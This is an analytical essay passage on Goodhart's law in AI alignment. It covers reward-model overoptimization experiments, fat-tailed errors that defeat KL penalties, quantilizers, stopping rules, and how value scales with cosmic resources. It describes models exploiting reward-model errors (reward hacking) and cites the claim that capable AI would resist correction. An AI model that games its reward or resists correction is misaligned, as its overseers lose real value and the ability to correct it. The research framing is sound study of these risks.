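The best of 1,000 options is about 3.24 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.9, the AI gets 2.92 of that. Out of a million options, it gets 4.38 of a possible 4.86. The loss grows from about 0.3 to about 0.5 standard deviations, but the AI keeps 90% of the gain in both cases. This percentage is measured from the average option, so it differs from the fraction retained, which is measured from extinction.

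Researchers call this kind of loss regressional Goodhart. A high score partly reflects high value and partly reflects lucky error, so the chosen option is usually worth less than its score suggests. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.9, only 81% of the apparent gain is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula, in which the gain in score divides between value and error in proportion to their variances. If nothing else is wrong with the objective, more optimization pressure always increases true value.

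### Errors with fat tails

Normally distributed errors almost never exceed five standard deviations. If errors are fat-tailed, huge ones are common enough that a top score is mainly evidence of a huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about an AI that accepts any option scoring above a threshold t, as t rises without limit. Both results assume that value and error are independent and that value has a finite average.

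- **The gain vanishes** if the error is fat-tailed and value has a sufficiently thinner tail. "Fat-tailed" here means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it. "Sufficiently thinner" means that the chance of a value above t, multiplied by some power of t greater than 1, becomes negligible next to the chance of an error above t. The accepted options are then worth no more on average than a random one.
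- **The gain grows without limit** if value has no upper bound and the error's tail is very thin, so that an error above t + 1 becomes negligibly rare compared with one above t. Normal errors satisfy this.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the case where value and error both follow power laws. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between score and value among the top options approaches 1 if value has the fatter tail, but eventually turns negative if error does. In one of their examples, it turns negative only when the AI accepts fewer than about one option in four million, so an objective can work well under strong selection and still fail when selection gets stronger.

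Developers who train language models on learned rewards often limit optimization pressure by penalizing the model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that fat-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose the chance that a response's reward exceeds x is 1/x³, so rewards above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A model that produces such responses once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 100 with a divergence of only 0.003. If those rewards are errors, true value barely changes. With normally distributed rewards, the same divergence allows a gain of at most 0.08 standard deviations.

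A model that exploits the errors in this way is only one of many that earn a high reward, and training may not produce it. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of token sequences. Most of the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous. A direct search for high-reward sequences found none that would raise the average by more than 0.03 without a large divergence. This suggests that the errors in those models are thin-tailed, but it doesn't prove it, because the tests measured rewards, not errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

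### When value is bounded and the error is not

If true value has a ceiling, a good option can score only so much on merit, while errors can add any amount. Say that true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two independent errors. One is exponential with an average of 0.01, so its tail falls by the same factor with each equal step. The other follows a power law: it is at least 0.01, and the chance that it exceeds a larger x is (0.01/x)³. The correlation between score and value is above 0.999 in both cases. The average true value of the accepted options is:

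| Share of options accepted | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 in a million | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.99 | 0.52 |

With the exponential error, selecting more strictly than the top 1% does not change the average true value of the selected options. With the power-law error, it gradually lowers that average back towards 0.5, the average of all options, and so erases the gains from selection. With normal errors, which have thinner tails than either, it raises the average for the selected options towards 1.

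El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove both patterns in the table and distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. For power-law errors, they suggest accepting at least about √(1/c² − 1) of the options, where c is the correlation. This minimum is 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99, and accepting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the example above, the rule gives 3% while the best share is close to 1%, so the rule is more cautious than necessary. They also ran numerical calculations with log-normal errors, in which true value rose, fell and then rose again. Kwa and colleagues' theorem covers log-normal errors, so the second rise cannot last.

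Capping the objective would also prevent the loss in the last column. If no score can exceed 1, about 1.5% of options tie for the top, and an AI that picks among them at random gets 0.99 on average however hard it searches. But designers need to know the upper limit of value to set the cap, and if value has no upper limit, any cap is an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its designers clipped its rewards.

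### Errors that depend on value

All these results assume that errors are as common among bad outcomes as among good ones. Without this assumption, even thin-tailed errors can be harmful. Kwa and colleagues give an example where value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right whenever value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The objective is unbiased at every level of value. But the highest scores nearly all come from mediocre options with large errors, so selection never gets beyond a value of 1, although value itself has no ceiling. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the tail of a normal error favours options at the top of the range, which makes it 1.)

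El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. Their error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of value, but its tail is fatter where value is lower. As the AI selects harder, it increasingly picks low-value outcomes, where the error's tail is fattest, and average value falls without limit. The error's average and variance alone aren't enough to predict this fall.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

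*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically, without relying on fat tails. It describes each policy an AI could follow by how often the AI takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and expected reward increases steadily in one direction across it. The angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's measures their disagreement. At zero degrees they rank all policies the same way, and at 180 degrees they rank them in the opposite order.

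In a flat example with two coordinates, x lies between −3 and 3 and y between −1 and 1. The true reward is y − 0.3x, the proxy is y + 0.3x, and the angle between them is about 33 degrees. The AI starts at x = 0 and y = 0 and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

1. It moves up and slightly to the right until it hits the wall at y = 1, where x = 0.3. True reward has risen from 0 to 0.91.
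2. It can't move up any further, but it can still raise the proxy by sliding right along the wall. True reward falls as it does so.
3. It stops in the corner at x = 3, where true reward is 0.1.

The proxy and the true reward agreed about y, which mattered most, so optimization helped until y reached its limit. After that, the only way left to raise the proxy was the one on which they disagreed. In a solid with many faces, the AI changes direction at each new face, and any of these turns may cause the true reward to start falling. The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn, which makes the true reward more likely to fall as pressure increases.

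To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares a side and random networks with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed them to make proxies at different angles to the true reward. True reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments. This percentage depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it doesn't estimate the rate in real training. It also understates how often a wrong proxy causes a large loss, because it leaves out cases where true reward levels off far below the best achievable value without dropping.

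They also derive a stopping rule for designers who know only that the true reward lies within some angle of the proxy. The rule divides the proxy's rate of increase, per unit of distance between policies, by its steepest possible slope. Optimization should stop when this ratio falls below the sine of the angle, because at that point at least one of the possible true rewards would start to fall. In the flat example, the sine of 33 degrees is 0.55. The ratio is 1 on the way to the wall and 0.29 along it, so the AI stops at the wall and keeps the 0.91.

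This caution can reduce the reward. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the wall would have earned 1.09 when 1.9 was available. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost less when the angle was small. The guarantee no longer holds if the designers' bound on the angle is too low. The designers also need to estimate how often a policy visits each state, which takes a lot of resources in a large environment.

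### Experiments on reward models

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and then optimize a language model against the reward model's scores. Measuring how this goes wrong takes many human judgments, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. The language models came from the GPT-3 series.

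They optimized against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the divergence from the original model. The gain in gold score followed these curves, where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

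Both curves rise and then fall. Under best-of-n, the gain returns to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks, and under reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

With independent normal errors, the gain would be proportional to d, so it would never fall. Regressional Goodhart can therefore explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on value, so responses with high errors also tend to be bad.

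Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started better, so it gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a penalty on divergence only stopped the process earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Collecting new labels during training should help more. If a and b stay the same, dividing the total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add b·d·log k to the gain.

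*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve still fitted, though a quadratic in d did about equally well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, possible responses have independent, normally distributed values, and M comparisons say which of two responses is better. With a divergence of K, the gain is at most

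√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

standard deviations, where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. Divergence beyond the logarithm can't add anything, so the pressure budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. While data is the limit, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, for instance a trillion instead of a thousand.

Experiments tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, and this relationship accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were noise-free. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted just as well. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighting of sampled responses, with no human labels or reinforcement learning.

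The pattern has held from GPT-3 to 2026 proxies with a few billion parameters, which is good evidence that it isn't specific to one family of models. None of these experiments optimizes a current frontier model, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for those models.

### From reward models to the whole future

In these experiments, a gold score of zero is the average score of the original model's responses, so a chatbot whose score falls back to zero is about as good as it was before optimization. For an AI that chooses among all possible futures, falling back to the average would lose almost everything if, as the last section discussed, valuable futures are extremely rare.

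The experiments also can't determine the shape of the value function. The gold score is a single number from another model, and nobody varied how well its components substitute for one another or tested whether it levels off as resources grow. The curves don't show what happens under far greater optimization pressure either. The fitted formula for best-of-n implies that the loss grows without limit, but the data only go up to choosing among 60,000 responses.

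Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating from their results. Their set-up leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want, and their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. The results still support the more modest conclusion that an objective learned from examples can be accurate where designers tested it and become worse than useless under more optimization pressure, and that a better objective can withstand more pressure before this happens.

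### Choosing at random from the best options

A quantilizer limits pressure directly. It starts from an ordinary source of actions, such as what a person in its position might do, ranks those actions by score, and picks one at random from the top share q. The table above therefore also describes quantilizers. Its bound on harm takes three steps:

1. The quantilizer discards all but the top share q of the ordinary actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest to fill the gap.
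2. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was.
3. For any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of an ordinary action.

If one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic, each choice by a quantilizer that uses the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. This bound holds even if designers don't know which actions are catastrophic or how the objective is wrong. But they need a sufficiently safe source of ordinary actions and a limit on the number of choices. Over 10,000 independent choices at that maximum rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%.

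In the last section's first example, where 1% of outcomes have random scores, a maximizer with enough options keeps about half of the achievable value. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% keeps 94%, one that picks from the top 3% keeps 97%, and one that picks from the top 0.2% keeps 75%. The best share depends on how common the errors are, but here a wide range of shares does far better than maximizing.

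The bound also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If an ordinary action has a one in a billion chance of curing a disease, choosing at random from the top 1% of actions can raise that chance to at most one in ten million. Even with a perfect objective and normally distributed value, the top 1% of actions average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.86 for the best of a million.

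*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* explains why ordinary or even random behaviour can be much safer than competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective rearranges the world to suit that objective. Similarly, an AI that does nothing at least leaves an electricity grid as people now run it. The paper argues that for sufficiently capable AIs in complex environments, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make a fixed objective about outcomes safe. It also establishes that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

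### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests stopping the optimizer once things seem to be getting worse, which doesn't require knowing the objective's errors. People only have to notice the decline and be able to stop the AI. In his example of happiness and beauty, suppose the AI uses spare resources before it takes any from beauty. If people start with 2 units each of happiness and beauty and stop the AI when beauty starts to fall, they keep 90% of the achievable value, as much as if the AI had left beauty alone. Starting from 3 units of each, they keep 99%.

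But people have to compare each state with the one just before it. If they compare it only with the starting world, they never stop the AI in the first case, since even the final total of 4.25 is better than the original 4. The method also works only if the change is gradual. An AI that plans ahead may go straight to the highest-scoring outcome, and people would then see no decline until it was complete.

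### Whether the breaking point can be found in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point where optimization turns harmful before reaching it. They say that training never quite produces a system that satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimization is incomplete, and that the objective never quite expresses what its designers want. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can tell whether they would lead to disaster under strong optimization. They add that a capable general-purpose AI would tend to resist correction, so people couldn't rely on stopping it after that point. They conclude that optimization of such systems needs a principled limit.

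The table of bounded values supports the central claim. One objective's error could always follow the exponential curve, while another's follows it in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and the power law in the remaining one. A thousand random tests would miss the difference nine times out of ten, yet under enough optimization pressure the first objective would keep 99% of the achievable value and the second would fall back to about half.

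Their condition about a mathematical description is important, however. Karwowski and colleagues can calculate in advance where to stop if they have a bound on the angle. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for reward models of different sizes because they had fitted their curves to other reward models whose gold scores they could measure. Both methods need information about true value that developers of a general-purpose AI may not have. But the quantilizer's bound shows that designers can limit the expected harm without locating the breaking point, if they have a safe source of ordinary actions.

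Maier and colleagues go further and call it plausible that strong optimization makes true value fall by default, possibly without limit. This doesn't follow from the fact that some error always remains, because a small enough error at every outcome is harmless at any pressure, and independent errors with thin tails leave most of the gain intact. Incomplete optimization, one of the shortcomings they list, can even reduce the harm, for example when optimization is stopped early. True value did fall under pressure in the reward-model experiments, but those cover a narrow range of systems, and it did not fall at all in most of the artificial environments that Karwowski and colleagues tried.

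## How value grows with resources, up to cosmic scale

A faulty objective can lead an AI to put part of its resources to good use and the rest into things of no value. How much value is lost depends on the shape of the value function, as the opening section showed for 100 units. An advanced AI might control billions of galaxies, and the loss would then depend mainly on how that total compares with the amount of resources at which value levels off.

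Let R be the resources available and q the share that goes to good use. Assume that the rest does no active harm, since even small harms can change these results a great deal. If value is linear, the fraction retained is simply q. A convenient bounded alternative is R/(R + K), which can never exceed 1. K is the amount of resources that achieves half of that limit. With this function,

fraction retained = q(R + K) / (qR + K).

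The table also includes a logarithmic function, ln(1 + R), which grows ever more slowly but has no limit.

| Share put to good use | Linear | Logarithmic, R = 10 billion | Bounded, R = 1,000K | Bounded, R = K | Bounded, R = K/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 99% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 80% | 91% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 70% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
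| One in a million | 0.0001% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.0001% |

An AI that puts 1% of its resources to good use therefore retains 91% of the achievable value if its resources are a thousand times K, but only about 1%, as with linear value, if they are a hundredth of K. A bound on value makes waste matter little only if the available resources are enough to bring value close to that bound. The logarithm retains the most value when the share put to good use is very small, because each hundredfold cut in that share lowers the retained value by the same 20 percentage points. But the 1 in ln(1 + R) also sets a scale. If R were 10 instead of 10 billion, putting 1% to good use would retain only 4%.

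Where the bound lies is a moral question, and the answers differ enormously. Suppose that common-sense utopia, which needs only one star system, achieves half the maximum value, so K is one star system. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 10²² stars within reach, and an AI that used nine of them well and wasted the others would retain 90% of the value. If K is instead a hundred times everything within reach, value is still bounded, but an AI that used 10²⁰ of those stars well would retain only about 1%.

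If true value is bounded at a low level, a small share of resources is enough, but the AI's objective has to provide that share. No bound helps if the share, q, is zero, as it can be when the AI's objective is linear.

The formula also covers resources that the AI uses inefficiently. If every unit goes to something that yields 1% as much value as the best use, the result is the same as putting 1% of the resources to their best use and wasting the rest.

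### Everything within reach

Physics limits how large R can be. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calls the region that people could ever influence the "affectable universe". It extends to galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away, because space is expanding too fast for even light leaving Earth today to reach anything farther. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

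Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, on linear views, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. They assume that the best feasible future uses nearly all of the 20 billion galaxies, that each can support about as much value as the Milky Way, and that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. On these views, a one in 10 billion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of the ideal Milky Way society.

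The results are very different for other shapes. If value is logarithmic in the number of stars put to good use, one average galaxy achieves 53% of the value that all 20 billion galaxies could. If value is bounded and K is one galaxy, it achieves half.

Linear views need not be linear at every scale. Doubling a society's resources may more than double what it can achieve, because a larger society can gain from specialization and trade. The claim is that such effects fade at very large scales, where one region of space is much like another. MacAskill (2025) mentions a possible exception in *Better Futures*, the collection that includes *No Easy Eutopia*. Someone with a linear view might spend resources on small chances of creating infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so additional resources would help less and less. But achieving such a future would still require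 aiming at something very specific.

### How scale can amplify an error

The claim that cosmic resources magnify small differences in values can mean several things. One is that the absolute loss grows, even though the fraction of value lost may stay the same. If value is linear in resources and an AI wastes 1% of what it has, it loses a hundredth of a star system's worth of value when it controls one star system, and 200 million galaxies' worth when it controls 20 billion galaxies. In both cases, the waste is as bad as a 1% risk that extinction replaces the best outcome. The absolute loss matters when it is compared with something that doesn't grow with resources, such as a sacrifice by people alive today.

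Entire galaxies recede out of reach every year, but Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion and argues that this relative loss is what matters. At that rate, a century's delay would lose one part in 50 million. Leaving aside other downsides of waiting, someone with a linear view should accept the delay if it would raise the expected share of resources put to good use by more than that.

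Scale can also bring more extreme uses within reach, which does lower the fraction retained. Like the moral theories in Scott Alexander's train illustration, rival accounts of wellbeing agree about ordinary cases, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that they are likely to diverge once a civilization can design new kinds of minds. Suppose an AI counts only pleasant experience, but what truly matters is knowledge, friendship and other objective goods:

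| Option | Pleasant experience | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10 | 9 |
| Education | 9 | 10 |
| Machines that feel only bliss | 1,000 | 0 |
| New minds with rich lives | 300 | 1,000 |

With only the first two options, the AI chooses medicine and retains 90% of the achievable value. With all four, the same objective leads it to build the bliss machines and retain none of the value. If value is linear, a thousand times as much medicine and education would still have left the fraction at 90%. The loss here comes from the new options, and more resources matter only if they make those options possible.

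Early decisions about resources may also become permanent. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of space settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. These might go to whoever arrives first, or everyone alive at the time might get an equal share and trade little afterwards. If a civilization lasts a billion years, an error that wastes 10% of its resources for a century and is then corrected loses one part in 100 million. If the first allocation makes the error permanent, the loss is 10%.

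Distance could make correction harder. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) explains that colonies beyond a certain distance can never report home. Let D be the greatest distance that light leaving now can ever cover, measured so that the expansion of space doesn't change the distances between galaxies. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light uses up d of this distance to reach a colony at distance d, and a message home uses up another d, so only colonies within D/2 can ever send word back. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so seven-eighths of the final civilization can never signal its home galaxy. If the ships travel at half the speed of light, the civilization fills a smaller volume, and 70% of it can never signal home.

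People at home could still send corrections to most of these colonies for a very long time, but would never learn whether anyone had followed them. Distance would not stop the colonies from correcting their own mistakes, so whether an early error lasts depends largely on whether the settlers, human or artificial, are able and willing to change course.

### What to do with each galaxy

A civilization that controls every reachable galaxy still has to decide what to fill them with. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on linear views the choice has to be almost exactly right:

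1. Each large region adds its own value, whatever happens in the others.
2. The best future therefore finds the arrangement with the most value per unit of resources and repeats it as often as possible. This could be a planet that lasts for an epoch or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.
3. Value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed across the likely uses, so nearly all of them yield far less than the best.
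4. A future that spends most of its resources on anything else therefore loses most of the achievable value.

The first step assumes more than that value grows linearly with total resources. Suppose the value of a future is √(xy), where x and y are the numbers of galaxies given to two different kinds of civilization. Value doubles when both numbers double, yet the best future divides the galaxies evenly between the two kinds. Someone who cares about variety between galaxies might hold a view like this.

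The third step makes the target narrow. Suppose there are a million possible uses, and take the best to be the level that only one use in a million exceeds. With a Pareto distribution, the chance that a use yields more than x times the minimum is x raised to the power of minus the exponent. If the exponent is 1.5, the best use yields 10,000 times the minimum and the median use 1.59 times, so the median is worth about 1/6,300 of the best. Thinner tails give very different results:

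| Distribution of value per unit | Median use, compared with the best | Uses at least half as good as the best |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 10, standard deviation 1 | 68% | 99.6% of all uses |
| Lognormal, standard deviation 1 in logarithms | 0.9% | 25 in a million |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 1.3% | 8 in a million |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 0.016% | 3 in a million |

If the normal distribution is right, almost any choice retains most of the value. Widening the range of choices also lowers the median's value relative to the best by more when the distribution has fat tails. With a trillion uses instead of a million, the median falls to one 63-millionth of the best under the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, but only to 59% under the normal distribution.

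The median describes an AI that picks a use for reasons unrelated to value. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely great futures are if people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes for their own sake. A random use is a reasonable model for that question, but a poor model of an AI with a nearly correct objective. The guarantee for small proportional errors in linear weights still applies, however fat the tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results imply that a fat tail in value can even help if it is fatter than the tail of the errors. Fat tails are dangerous when the objective misses whatever makes the best uses so good.

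Errors lose less value under bounded views, because having more resources can make up for using them inefficiently. Suppose an AI puts all its resources into the median use under the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5. It retains 14% of the value if its resources are a thousand times K and 99% if they are a million times K. It can also do well by putting a small share of its resources to exactly the right use.

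### Evidence for fat tails

Moorhouse and MacAskill draw analogies with wealth, city sizes, sales of creative works, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes, all of which have fat tails. Like the earlier wealth analogy, most of these examples show only that such distributions are common. Highly cited papers, for instance, are easier to find and so gain more citations, but nobody has shown that a similar process determines how good different arrangements of matter are. The health example is closer because it compares the good done per dollar, but it concerns ways of helping people rather than things that are valuable in themselves.

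Reports of intense experiences bear more directly on intrinsic value. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about moments of bliss connected with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote these reports and admit that both writers were probably exaggerating.

They also cite a small survey from *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023), which asked people on an online work platform to compare their most intense pleasure with their second most intense, and to do the same for pain. Removing likely bots and careless answers left 97 of the 110 responses, with further exclusions for each analysis. The median respondent described the most intense experience as twice as intense as the next, for both pleasure and pain. Simulated experiences drawn from a lognormal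 distribution matched the answers better than those drawn from a normal one. If experiences followed a Pareto distribution, a median ratio of 2 would imply an exponent of 1, a fatter tail than any in the table.

The answers are hard to interpret, however. The same people also rated their experiences from 0 to 10, and the median ratings for pain were 9.6 and 8.0, a ratio of only 1.2. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze intense experiences together at the top of such scales. People may also exaggerate when asked for a ratio. The researchers call their support for the hypothesis tentative. Even if it is correct, it implies that the most intense experiences are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, whereas the best use in the example above yields 10,000 times as much as the worst.

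The survey also measured intensity per experience, but the argument depends on value per unit of resources. If an experience twice as intense takes twice as much energy to produce, a galaxy devoted to producing it yields no more total intensity. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that Russell's and Dostoevsky's brains were very similar, so quite different minds might be capable of far better experiences. This is a good reason to think the best uses of resources could be far better than anything people know, but it doesn't show how much worse the likely alternatives would be, since a civilization that could build such minds might have many good designs to choose from.

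Moorhouse and MacAskill add that someone who is unsure whether the tail is fat should still expect a fat-tailed distribution. This is mathematically right, because the fattest tail in any mixture dominates the extremes. But the fraction of value retained depends on how one averages. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to the normal distribution and 10% to the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5. The median use retains 68% of the best use's value under the normal distribution and almost nothing under the Pareto, which averages to 61%. If the two distributions share a unit of value, however, the best use has an expected value of about 1,013 and the median use about 9, which is less than 1% of the best. The small chance of a fat tail dominates this second calculation because much more value is at stake if the tail is fat. The claim that uncertainty alone makes the target narrow therefore depends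 on comparing amounts of value between the two hypotheses.

### A bound on the value of the whole universe

A bound may lie within reach and still provide little protection if other civilizations have already used most of the room below it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the most natural bounded view limits the value of the universe as a whole, including whatever exists outside the affectable part. Let B be the amount of well-used resources elsewhere, which nothing in our civilization can change. Then:

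1. If our civilization goes extinct, total value is B/(B + K).
2. If it puts a share q of its resources to good use, total value is (B + qR)/(B + qR + K).
3. The difference is what our civilization adds, KqR/((B + K)(B + K + qR)).

Dividing this by the same expression with q = 1 gives

fraction retained = q(B + K + R) / (B + K + qR).

This is the earlier formula with B + K in place of K, so value elsewhere has the same effect as a higher bound. Suppose again that R is 1,000 times K and that 1% goes to good use. The AI retains 91% of the achievable value if nothing of value exists elsewhere, 48% if B is a hundredth of R, 2% if B equals R, and 1% if B is 100 times R.

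B could be that large. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024), Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the universe is at least 154 times the size of the part within reach, because astronomers have found no sign of the curvature that a smaller universe would have. If civilizations are spread evenly through it, more than 99% of them are beyond our influence. The existence of other civilizations is speculative, so Tarsney and Thomas are much more confident in their estimate of past life on Earth, which includes at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. But that number is negligible beside the 10⁵² lives that, on one estimate, a spacefaring civilization could support.

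Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result for views that multiply average wellbeing by a bounded function of population size. When the unaffected population is large enough, such views rank outcomes as if each new life added its wellbeing minus the average wellbeing of the unaffected population. Average utilitarianism, which values a world by its average wellbeing, illustrates why. If N lives with average wellbeing c exist anyway, adding n lives with average wellbeing w raises the overall average by n(w − c)/(N + n), which is almost proportional to n as long as n is much smaller than N. If N is a hundred times the largest possible n, creating half the largest possible number of lives achieves 50.2% of the possible gain. However, new lives add value only if their average wellbeing is above c, so filling a galaxy with moderately happy people makes the world worse if the inhabitants of other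 galaxies are happier on average.

For a directly bounded function, near-linearity also depends on how the function levels off. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that our contribution is tiny compared with the whole and that concave functions are nearly linear over small intervals. This argument requires the slope to stay almost constant across the interval. The slope of T/(T + K) changes slowly once the total T is large. With 1 − e^(−T/K), the type of bounded function in the opening section, each additional unit reduces the slope by the same proportion, however much value already exists. B therefore cancels out of the fraction retained. With R at 1,000 times K, putting 1% to good use retains over 99.99% of the value that our civilization could add, whatever the size of B. That value becomes extremely small when B is large, so people who hold such a view have hardly any reason to care whether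 1% or all of R is put to good use.

Uncertainty about B weakens the argument further. Suppose value is again T/(T + K), with R at 1,000 times K, and that either nothing of value exists elsewhere or B is a hundred times R. A perfect future for our civilization adds about ten million times as much value in the first case as in the second, so the first case dominates the expected value even if it is very unlikely. With 1% credence in the first case, an AI that puts 1% of its resources to good use retains 91% of the expected value. With a credence of one in a million, it still retains 83%. Treating this kind of bounded value as linear in practice therefore requires being almost certain that other civilizations exist.

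An infinite universe causes a different problem, even if it seems to provide that certainty. If B is infinite, total value is already at its limit, so nothing our civilization does can add to it, and the fraction retained is zero divided by zero. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that the views they study could compare such worlds by the additive rule that holds in the limit, at least when the worlds differ only in a finite part. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to define average wellbeing in an infinite population. Another option is to bound the difference humanity makes instead of total value, which removes B from the formula, but such views also face serious objections.

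## When small amounts of bad count against a bounded good

An AI that wastes most of its resources can still achieve most of the possible value if value levels off early enough and the waste is harmless. If some of the resources produce suffering, the result depends on how a bounded view combines goods with bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same future. Suppose the ceiling applies only to what our own civilization adds, so that we can leave out whatever exists elsewhere in the universe.

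### Two ways to combine goods and bads

Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the bounded function to the difference. Separate aggregation applies a function to each total and then subtracts. With g units of good, b units of bad and the function f(x) = x/(x + K) from the last section,

joint value = f(g − b)

separate value = f(g) − f(b).

If the bads outweigh the goods, joint value is −f(b − g).

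Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a plan that produces 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a plan that produces 5 units of good and no bad. If K is 1, the plans score 0.90 and 0.83 under joint aggregation, so the first ranks higher. They score 0.41 and 0.83 under separate aggregation, so the second ranks higher.

Some statements of the bounded view aggregate goods and bads jointly without using that term. Forethought, which published *No Easy Eutopia*, defines bounded total utilitarianism in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) as a function with an upper limit applied to the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A miserable life enters that sum as a negative number, so it cancels a happy one before the limit applies. Moorhouse and MacAskill, by contrast, find it more natural to aggregate goods and bads separately.

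Now suppose that an AI controls a million star systems and that K is one system, so a single system of flourishing lives gets halfway to the ceiling. Each system contains either flourishing or misery, and a system of misery is as bad as a system of flourishing is good. The fraction of the achievable value retained is:

| Share that is bad | Linear | Joint | Separate | Separate, no limit on bads |
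|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99998% | over 99.999% | 91% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9998% | over 99.999% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.998% | over 99.999% | 9% | −900% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | over 99.999% | 0.1% | −99,900% |

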